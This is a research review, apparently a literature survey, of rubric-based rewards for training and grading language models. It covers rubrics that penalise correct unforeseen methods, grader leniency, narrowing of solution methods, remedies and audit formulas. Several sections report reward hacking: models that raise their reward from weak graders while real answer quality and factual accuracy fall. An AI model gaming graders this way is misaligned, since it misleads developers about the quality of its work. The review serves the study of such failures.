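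The smaller gain, on GPQA, is more convincing than the gain on HealthBench. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so a habit that earned higher grades from GPT-4o-mini would have raised both scores even if it didn't improve the answers. GPQA is multiple-choice, so the model has to pick the right option. The GPQA gain therefore suggests that rubric training made the model correct more often, although the test doesn't assess the methods the model used.

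A further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
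| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues also found that one fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for each question. The most useful rubrics were thus specific to the question and based on a known solution, but such rubrics are also the most likely to include steps that only that solution needs.

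### Rubrics drawn from published papers

A research plan has no final answer that a grader can check, and a question can have many good plans, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their rubrics from published papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal, a list of criteria that a valid plan should meet, and a reference solution. A second model selected the best version and kept ten criteria. The machine learning set has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper. The researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

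The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Only the grader had the rubric and the reference solution. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found no violation, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Early versions produced longer and longer plans, so the researchers penalized any plan of more than 750 words.

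To test the result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, its plans averaged 7.89 and the original model's 7.31. The experts considered the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but less feasible. The trained model won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity about how to carry out the plan.

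The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. They agreed less with the automated evaluation. When a panel of three leading models compared the same plans under the experts' guidelines, its majority verdicts had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' verdicts.

#### A different valid plan

One of the published examples shows how a criterion can carry over a paper's own method. Its goal is to design a system that improves the documentation language models receive for software tools. The system must be automatic, work for many tools and learn from the models' experience with them. Five of the ten criteria restate these requirements. The others include learning by trial and error as people do, keeping the exploration diverse, and deciding when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation.

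An alternative plan could collect the tool calls that fail in everyday use, rewrite the passages that caused them, and stop when the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks levels off. This might be a sound way to reach the goal, but it has no exploration phase and never compares versions, so a strict grader would mark it as failing three of the ten criteria. If seven other plans in its group followed the paper and met all ten, the alternative would score 0.7 and have an advantage of −2.65.

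The experts' approval makes this only slightly less worrying. They did not consider 16% of the criteria necessary, which is one or two in an average rubric. Experts may also accept a familiar step as necessary because they have not thought of an alternative. In one test, even the models' summaries of the papers' own solutions met only 24% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues attribute this to vague summaries that left out important details.

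Training on thousands of papers may partly correct for the peculiarities of each one. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, which suggests that it learned general planning habits and not just the methods of particular papers. The study did not measure whether unusual but valid plans became rarer.

#### Criteria that repeat the question

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize these rubrics for a different reason in *PaperGym*. They gave a language model each question and its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. It identified 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set and 34% in their preprint set. A model answering the question can earn those points by paraphrasing it. The objection is fair, but a criterion that repeats a stated constraint is still useful if the grader checks that the plan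 satisfies it, which Goel and colleagues' general guidelines were meant to ensure.

To reduce the share of criteria that repeat the question, Wang and colleagues write the question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. A model then combines criteria based on the question with criteria based on the answer and keeps the ten most important. This cut the share of repeated criteria to 3.7%.

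It may also tie the rubric more closely to one paper. Wang and colleagues argue against training a model to imitate a single reference plan because a research question "admits many valid plans". The same argument applies to criteria that come from that plan, though less strongly if they describe general principles. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals but only 37% on a test of PaperGym's method criteria. The lower score could mean that PaperGym's criteria are better at exposing weak plans or that they reject good plans that differ from the paper, and an average score can't distinguish between the two.

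### Credit that stronger graders reject

A rubric reward can also fail because the grader gives credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects. The panel evaluated the answers but had no influence on training.

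Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject and grader | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
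| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising late in training while the panel's score levelled off, so most of the model's apparent progress in that period was not real by the panel's standard. The medical result was similar for larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These percentages are conservative, because a credit counted as wrong only if the panel was unanimous.

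The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

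Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern with a newer model in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it on different questions. The score from a stronger grader peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and then fell by more than 20 points by step 600, even though the training reward stayed high. Goel and colleagues saw scores from the two kinds of grader begin to diverge after about 120 steps, and used the version of their model from step 100. Stopping early can limit the damage, but a developer needs some evidence besides the training reward to know when to stop.

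Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes fewer resources than a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal can be used to detect when learning has stalled, but it doesn't measure whether the rubric has the right criteria.

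While these errors give too much credit, a correct answer that the rubric did not foresee receives too little. Mahmoud and colleagues counted verdicts in which a grader denied credit that the panel gave. For GPT-4o-mini, such verdicts made up 7% of medical verdicts and 4% of science verdicts. But the panel used the same rubrics, so this count would not include credit lost because a criterion demands an unnecessary step.

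### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Seeing the rubric must therefore have reversed the panel's verdict on at least 64% of prompts.

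The panel also rated the answers on five qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7, without using the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a formatting feature. Less than 9% went to criteria that depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. During training, the share of the first group that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second fell from 52% to 50%. Answers also grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

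In science, the model trained with the strong grader came closer to the original. The panel preferred it on 38% of prompts when judging without the rubric, and its overall quality fell by only about 0.3 points. The strong grader reduced the decline in both subjects, but the original model still did better.

The verdicts reached without a rubric may be wrong. In Ma and colleagues' study of mathematical proofs, models without a rubric or reference answer overrated polished but faulty arguments, and medical judges without a rubric could likewise miss an important omission. The panel may also share blind spots with the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and describe the link between the rubrics' content and the decline as a correlation. Still, false claims increased, so the panel's preference is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

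This pattern could worsen some unforeseen correct answers. A model that solved the slope problem using energy could raise its reward by adding an unnecessary force calculation. The answer would still be correct, but the model would have learned to include the expected method.

### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to how rubrics add up points. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points on easier items. A correct judgment about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, which takes far less skill.

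The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One criterion in this second set is whether an answer states an urgent referral clearly. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

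The problem was present in the reward even before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Recommending a needless, risky test had almost no effect.

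They then kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, awarding points only if the answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the grader score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the decline. In medicine, how the criteria were combined caused a substantial part of the loss, but more than half of it remained after either grading change.

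The result does not hold in every domain. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in writing and mostly preferred it in dialogue. In science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%. Because these two judges disagreed so much, the study can't establish whether rubric training made the science answers better or worse.

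Grouping criteria may also be worse for unforeseen answers. Suppose a group contains four steps worth 2 points each, and a valid shortcut makes one of them unnecessary. An answer that uses the shortcut loses 2 points if the points are summed, but all 8 if the group is scored all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing scoring is useful when every criterion in the group is necessary, as in an emergency protocol, and harmful when one of them is specific to the rubric author's method.

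### Whether training narrows the range of methods

No study appears to have counted the correct methods a model uses before and after training on rubric scores. The claim that such training drives out unforeseen correct answers is therefore an inference from how the algorithm works. Existing measurements make the inference more plausible, but they either track the variety of answers without identifying methods, or track methods under a different reward.

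Rubric training seems to make answers more alike. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench with an ordinary rubric reward. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words, fell throughout training, and answers to the same question became closer in meaning. Yang and colleagues found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer ran to the length limit. Entropy averaged 0.295, compared with 0.347 in a run that randomly left out some criteria at each step.

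These measures do not show which method an answer uses. A model could always solve the slope problem with forces but word its answers in many ways, or alternate between forces and energy while writing in a rigid template.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model to suggest improvements to software, including recommendation systems, and measured variety in wording and in method separately. The reward came from a second model, trained on past code changes to predict which suggestions would work, rather than from a rubric. Another language model sorted the suggestions into families of methods. By the end of training, measures of variety in wording had changed by 2 to 8%, while measures of variety in method had changed by 18 to 29%, with suggestions concentrated in fewer families.

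A more accurate reward concentrated the suggestions further in one family. Zou and colleagues compared three versions of the predicting model, which ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common family made up 49%, 59% and 62% of the suggestions respectively, probably because a more accurate reward favours the leading family more consistently. If rubric rewards behave the same way, better graders would not preserve a variety of methods and might even reduce it.

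*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an even sharper narrowing when the reward came from running experiments. Versions of two common ideas made up 51 of 128 research ideas at the start and 119 by the 68th round. The model had converged on simple ideas that reliably earned a positive reward.

A model can lose solution methods during training even when a program can check its answers. For *DyJR* (2026), researchers taught a model five families of solutions to database queries and then trained it with GRPO. Afterwards, for 95% of questions, the model used only one family across 32 attempts. On a small set of 50 mathematics problems, the GRPO model also used fewer strategies than the untrained one, although that count included strategies that led to wrong answers.

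These results make it harder to attribute the loss of a method to a rubric. If a model trained on the slope rubric stopped using energy conservation, it might have done so even with a reward that accepted both solutions. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on questions with several known methods. One copy would be scored with a rubric that omits one of the methods, and the other would receive credit for any correct answer. If use of the omitted method declined more in the first copy, that would be evidence that the rubric contributed to the decline.

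Losing a method does not always matter. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) cautions that having more valid solutions is not inherently better, because some may be risky or costly. But relying on fewer methods may make a model less adaptable. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the average reward rose on the training task and fell slightly on other tasks. Suggestions from the most common family became more successful, while those from less common families became less successful.

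## Tested ways to credit unforeseen correct answers

Developers have tried to make rubric grading fairer to unusual answers by rewriting criteria, changing how training uses them, or replacing them with checks that accept any valid approach. Most of these remedies make credit easier to earn, so wrong answers can gain credit as well as correct ones. A good trial would count how many of each gain credit, but none of the trials below reports separate results for correct answers that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

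### Criteria about outcomes

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes and revises rubrics. For each question, the model drafts five and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for anything the draft missed and removes misleading ones.

In one of the steps that add criteria, the model writes an answer that meets the whole current rubric, a separate reviewer lists what is still missing, and the model turns the gaps into new criteria. The instructions warn that the answer is "one valid derivation among many" and set two tests for each new criterion:

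- Could an answer meet the criterion and still be wrong about the central question?
- Could an answer reach the correct result by another valid route and fail the criterion?

If the answer to either question is yes, the model should drop the criterion, rephrase it or give it a low weight.

The slope rubric's criterion "Finds the acceleration (5 m/s²)" fails both tests, because a solution by forces with a mistake in the last line meets it and the energy solution does not. The criterion for the correct speed passes both. To guard against lucky guesses, the rubric's author might give 4 points for the speed and 6 for deriving it without error from a principle that applies to the block. The energy solution would then earn all 10 points. But the grader would have to decide for itself whether a derivation is valid, and Ma and colleagues found that models without a detailed rubric overrated polished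 but faulty proofs.

To test the pipeline, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubrics and again with expert-written rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method. The step that contains the two tests raised the correlation only from 0.388 to 0.395, and the researchers did not try the step without those tests. Expert rubrics are also an imperfect standard, because a generated rubric that accepts several methods will agree less with an expert rubric that requires one.

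Another instruction in the pipeline works against the two tests. It tells the model to look for shallow criteria to remove, and gives a criterion that asks for a result "using [specific method]" as a good example.

Comparing strong and weak models may catch some rigid criteria. The pipeline removes a criterion if the strong model's answers meet it less often than the weak model's by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the strong model uses energy in three of its five sample answers, and the weak model uses forces in all three of its answers. The strong model then meets the acceleration criterion 40% of the time and the weak model 100%, so the pipeline removes it. If both models always use forces, the criterion stays. The comparison also takes a fair amount of computation, since choosing among five drafts of about 21 criteria requires nearly 2,500 grader verdicts per question.

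### Separate paths and equivalent steps

A rubric can instead list several routes, each with its own criteria, and the grader scores an answer on one of them. For the slope question, the rubric's author could write a force route and an energy route, each worth 10 points.

Answers are harder to score when valid solution paths differ in length. *SoK*, the review of legal grading, gives the example of an exam in which the answer to question A, worth 4 points, determines whether question B, worth 6, arises. A candidate who gives a defensible "no" to A never reaches B. Marking them out of 10 penalizes a lawful solution, while marking them out of 4 and scaling up gives full marks for less work. The review concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for the total.

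When an answer takes a path that nobody foresaw, *SoK* recommends sending it to the examiner, whatever the automatic grader's confidence. It also suggests that a rubric might reserve up to a tenth of its points for qualities such as an unforeseen but sound solution. That would raise the energy solution's score only from 2 points to 3, so sending it to the examiner matters far more. According to the review, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader on legal answers with alternative paths. Combining automatic grading with human checks may also save less work than it seems to. In one calculus exam that the review cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items to match the accuracy of human grading.

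MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, instructs its graders to put mathematical validity ahead of the marking scheme (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). If a proof uses a different but valid method, graders match its steps to the rubric's checkpoints with the "same logical role" and award those points. They may not deduct points merely because the proof omits a step in the rubric.

In the slope example, the conservation of energy equation could replace Newton's second law, and solving it for the speed could replace integrating. The energy solution has no step that corresponds to finding the acceleration, so a fair score depends on the rule against penalizing omissions.

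Graders given this instruction still needed good rubrics. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a language model wrote the first rubrics, and some were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches. The MathArena team substantially revised most of them by hand. They also found that small wording problems misled the graders and caused much of the disagreement with human scores.

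Three models then graded each proof, and the lowest score counted because model graders tend to be generous. For proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, the final human score was 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same proofs 66.1%, Claude 58.9% and GPT-5.4 47.0%, and the combined procedure gave 46.4%. Taking the lowest score reduces undeserved credit for wrong proofs, but it can also deny credit to valid proofs that use unusual methods. If each of three independent graders has an 80% chance of recognizing a valid method, the chance that all three do is only 51%. MathArena reduces this risk by having graders read each other's assessments and score again when their scores differ widely.

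#### Finding a closer reference solution

*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) starts with many reference solutions to each problem, taken from an online mathematics forum. A model groups the solutions by similarity, finds the group closest to the answer it is grading, and writes a rubric from that group. A solution that uses energy would thus get a rubric about energy, if someone had posted a similar solution.

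The researchers compared several versions of this method with human grades for AI-written olympiad proofs. The table shows the average error in points out of 7:

| What the grader used | MathArena proofs | International olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| The closest reference, without a rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| A rubric from the closest reference | 1.49 | 1.26 |
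| A rubric based on milestones in that reference | 1.26 | 1.20 |

A milestone is an intermediate statement that the answer must prove in the same or an equivalent form. Averaging scores from repeated grading did not consistently improve results for most versions, so the gains did not come simply from more computation.

Mahdavi and colleagues did not test a rubric based on one fixed reference for every answer, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from matching the method and how much from having any detailed rubric. The process takes five model calls, but three prepare material that the grader can reuse for every answer to the same problem. It suits olympiad problems, which have many published solutions, better than research questions, which may have only one. It also treats a contradiction with the reference as an error, so a correct answer with an unforeseen result would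 still lose points.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and grade handwritten calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. For most questions, the model graded each answer twice in separate calls, once with a fixed rubric that gave points for particular steps and once with a flexible rubric that gave credit for any sound reasoning, including uncommon methods. The student received the higher of the two scores.

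One 3-point question asked for the sum of an infinite series. A student set up the correct sum but included a confusing line and did not simplify the result. The answer received 2 points under the fixed rubric and 3 under the flexible one. The teaching assistant also gave it 3.

On all four quizzes the researchers compared, the higher of the two rubric scores was closer on average to the teaching assistants' scores than the score from either rubric alone. However, across the whole study, the system's scores averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants'. Taking the higher score can only raise scores, so it would tend to narrow that gap whether or not the answers deserved the extra points.

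Yu and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers gained points. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the system's evaluations and judged 10.7% incorrect. Apart from transcription errors, the main faults were that the system took too many points off valid methods that the rubric did not list, and that it was too lenient towards explanations that followed familiar steps but contained incorrect reasoning. The study does not count these faults separately.

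An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Suppose the fixed rubric accepts 50% of unforeseen correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the flexible rubric accepts 80% and 20%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them accepts:

- 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of unforeseen correct answers
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of wrong answers

In a set with 5 unforeseen correct answers and 40 wrong ones, adding the flexible rubric gives credit to two more correct answers and about seven more wrong ones. It adds more correct answers than wrong ones only if the set has at least 45 unforeseen correct answers for every 100 wrong ones.

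The rule also discards useful information because it counts only the higher score. Yu and colleagues note that the flexible rubric sometimes gives the lower one, for example when steps that look correct on their own do not fit together.

A simpler safeguard from the same study may be more useful. The researchers flagged answers for human review if they reached the correct final result but scored below full marks. This would flag the energy solution without automatically raising any scores, but it would miss a correct answer with an unforeseen result.

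### Changing the criteria during training

In training, Yang and colleagues randomly drop part of each rubric at every step. They grade all answers in a group with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra grader calls.

Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none. The highest medical score during training was about the same with or without dropout, so the method mainly limited the later decline.

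These results show that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but they can't show whether unforeseen correct answers did better, because the stronger grader used the same rubrics. A calculation suggests that dropout gives such answers limited help. In the earlier group of eight research plans, seven meet all ten criteria and a valid alternative fails three. If the developer drops five criteria at random, only 21 of the 252 possible selections, or one in twelve, remove all three that the alternative fails. All eight plans then tie and the alternative escapes its penalty. In every other case, its advantage is still −2.65. If the alternative failed only one criterion, it would escape the penalty half the time.

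Yang and colleagues also tried dropping criteria with similar meanings together, which raised the stronger grader's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. If the three criteria in the example were grouped this way and the developer dropped them half the time, the alternative would avoid all three half the time instead of one time in twelve. But the steps of one method may not be similar enough in meaning for a program to group them.

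A developer can also adjust the rubric as the model changes. Yang and colleagues tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the model's current answers differ. In medicine, it ended with an average of 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. It could also lower the scores of answers that use unforeseen methods. If a model solves half of its slope problems with energy, its answers differ on the criteria about forces, so those criteria would gain weight.

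Other systems rewrite the criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues mention SibylSense, which alternates between updating its criteria and generating answers meant to challenge them. Such a system would help unforeseen correct answers only if it searched for correct answers with low scores and could tell that they were correct without relying on the rubric.

### Checks that accept any valid route

A proof checker such as Lean can credit unforeseen correct answers because it accepts any valid proof of a statement. The two different proofs about 3SUM could both pass. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test with 41 statements from recent mathematics papers. A language model translated each statement into Lean, a human expert checked the translation, and other models tried to prove it. GPT-5.5, the best model in the spring of 2026, proved 17% of them. That figure is out of date, since AI systems have since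 produced computer-checked proofs of much harder results, including the exponent of matrix multiplication.

Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement answers the question. If a grader's formal statement were "the exponent is 2", a proof that the exponent is 9/4 could not pass. The solver could state its own theorem, but then a person or a model would have to check that the theorem answers the question.

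Code can check results in a wider range of subjects. For questions with a final answer, MathArena uses a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, with a language model as a second check. Their verdicts differ on fewer than 1% of answers. This method would accept the energy solution, but it would also accept a lucky guess. MathArena's proof graders can also run code to verify algebra and calculations.

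Outside mathematics, the answers a program can confirm depend on its assumptions. A simulation of the block would give 5 m/s because the question says the slope has no friction. For a real slope, somebody would have to measure the friction first, because a simulation that left it out would confirm a wrong answer.

For a claim about the world, the closest equivalent is to repeat the experiment. Replication doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the claim, but it takes time and money. One attempt may not be conclusive, because an experiment with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. A developer could hardly replicate an experiment for each of thousands of training answers. A research plan has no result to replicate, so its grade still depends on expert judgment.

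### Ideas from grant funding

Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots among proposals whose scores are too close to separate. This gives proposals near the funding line a fair chance, but it would not help the energy solution, which scored 2 points, far below the pass mark of 7. Drawing lots to decide which answers pass would also add noise to a benchmark.

The reasoning behind lotteries is still useful in training. If tiny differences between scores carry no information, a developer can treat those scores as tied. In the earlier example of one answer at 0.79 and seven at 0.80, rounding to one decimal place would make all eight scores equal and remove the penalty. But rounding would also hide some small, real differences, and it would not help an answer that scored 0.2.

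Another rule, the "golden ticket", lets one enthusiastic reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others would reject. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of championing an excellent but unusual proposal and a 5% chance of championing a poor one. If they judge independently, at least one will champion the excellent proposal 76% of the time and the poor one 19% of the time.

The counterpart in grading is to accept an answer if any grader accepts it. This has the same weakness as taking the higher of two scores. The rule is riskier in training than in funding. A funder can limit each reviewer to one ticket and wastes only one grant if the reviewer is wrong, but a model that finds a wrong argument one grader accepts can use it in thousands of answers. Language models also tend to make the same errors as each other, so adding more of them as graders would get fewer unusual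 answers accepted than the calculation suggests.

Carson and colleagues found that biomedical researchers preferred projects with divided reviews. Reviewers may disagree about a research plan because some see a large possible benefit and others a high risk. But when graders disagree about an answer that is either right or wrong, at least one of them has made a mistake, which is a reason for expert review but not for a higher score.

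Funders could also ask reviewers to score a project's risk separately from its possible return, so that a high-risk, high-return project does not get a middling overall score. Separate scores would also suit AI-written research plans. Experts found the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model sounder but less feasible, and one overall score would hide that difference. A finished derivation no longer has a plan's risk, but a rubric can still score correctness separately from agreement with the expected method. The energy solution would get full marks for correctness and low marks for following the expected steps, and a benchmark of correctness would use only the first score.

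### Auditing a grader

A developer who keeps an imperfect rubric can still measure its errors. Suppose a benchmark's graders accept 90% of conventional correct answers, 50% of unforeseen correct answers and 10% of wrong answers. They grade two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional correct answers | 60% | 35% |
| Unforeseen correct answers | 0% | 35% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 30% |
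| **Share of answers that are correct** | **60%** | **70%** |
| **Share that graders accept** | **58%** | **52%** |

Model A's score is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58. Model B's is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.52. Model B is right more often, but the benchmark ranks it lower.

The developer can correct a score if two error rates are known:

**Share correct = (score − acceptance rate for wrong answers) ÷ (acceptance rate for correct answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers)**

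Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Half of Model B's correct answers are unforeseen, so graders accept (90% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 70% of its correct answers. The formula then recovers the true figure:

**(0.52 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.70**

If the developer instead uses the 90% rate for conventional answers, perhaps because someone measured it on Model A, the result is much too low:

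**(0.52 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.525**

The same calculation gives Model A its correct 60%, so the benchmark still ranks the models in the wrong order, and the correction makes that ranking look more trustworthy. The developer has to estimate the acceptance rates separately for each model.

#### How many answers to check

To estimate a rate to within a chosen margin with 95% confidence, the developer needs about this many checked answers:

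**Number of answers = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²**

Estimating Model B's 70% acceptance rate for correct answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 correct answers, and estimating its 10% rate for wrong answers equally closely takes about 139 wrong ones. A random sample of roughly 460 of Model B's answers would contain enough of both. Experts or a proof checker must judge these answers without using the rubric, or the audit will repeat the rubric's mistakes.

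The rarer unforeseen correct answers are, the more answers the developer has to check to estimate the 50% rate for them. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 unforeseen correct answers. The developer would find that many in about 275 of Model B's answers. If only 2% of a model's answers were correct and unforeseen, the developer would have to check about 4,800.

Once experts have checked 460 random answers from Model B, the developer hardly needs the correction formula, because the share the experts found correct estimates the model's accuracy with a margin of about 4 points. The corrected score would have a margin of about 6 points, even if the benchmark's overall score were known exactly, because errors in the two estimated rates add error to the result. The formula saves work only when rates measured on one model also apply to another, and they don't when the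 second model uses more unforeseen methods.

The checked answers are more useful if the developer keeps accepted and rejected ones apart:

**Share correct = score × share of accepted answers that are correct + (1 − score) × share of rejected answers that are correct**

About 94% of Model B's accepted answers and 44% of its rejected answers are correct. Weighting these rates by the shares of answers accepted (52%) and rejected (48%) gives an estimated overall accuracy of 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.44 = 0.70. With 460 checked answers, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

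A much smaller check would show that something is wrong. Only 14% of Model A's rejected answers are correct, compared with 44% of Model B's. By checking fifty rejected answers from each model, the experts would usually detect that difference, and they could see which methods the rubric had missed.
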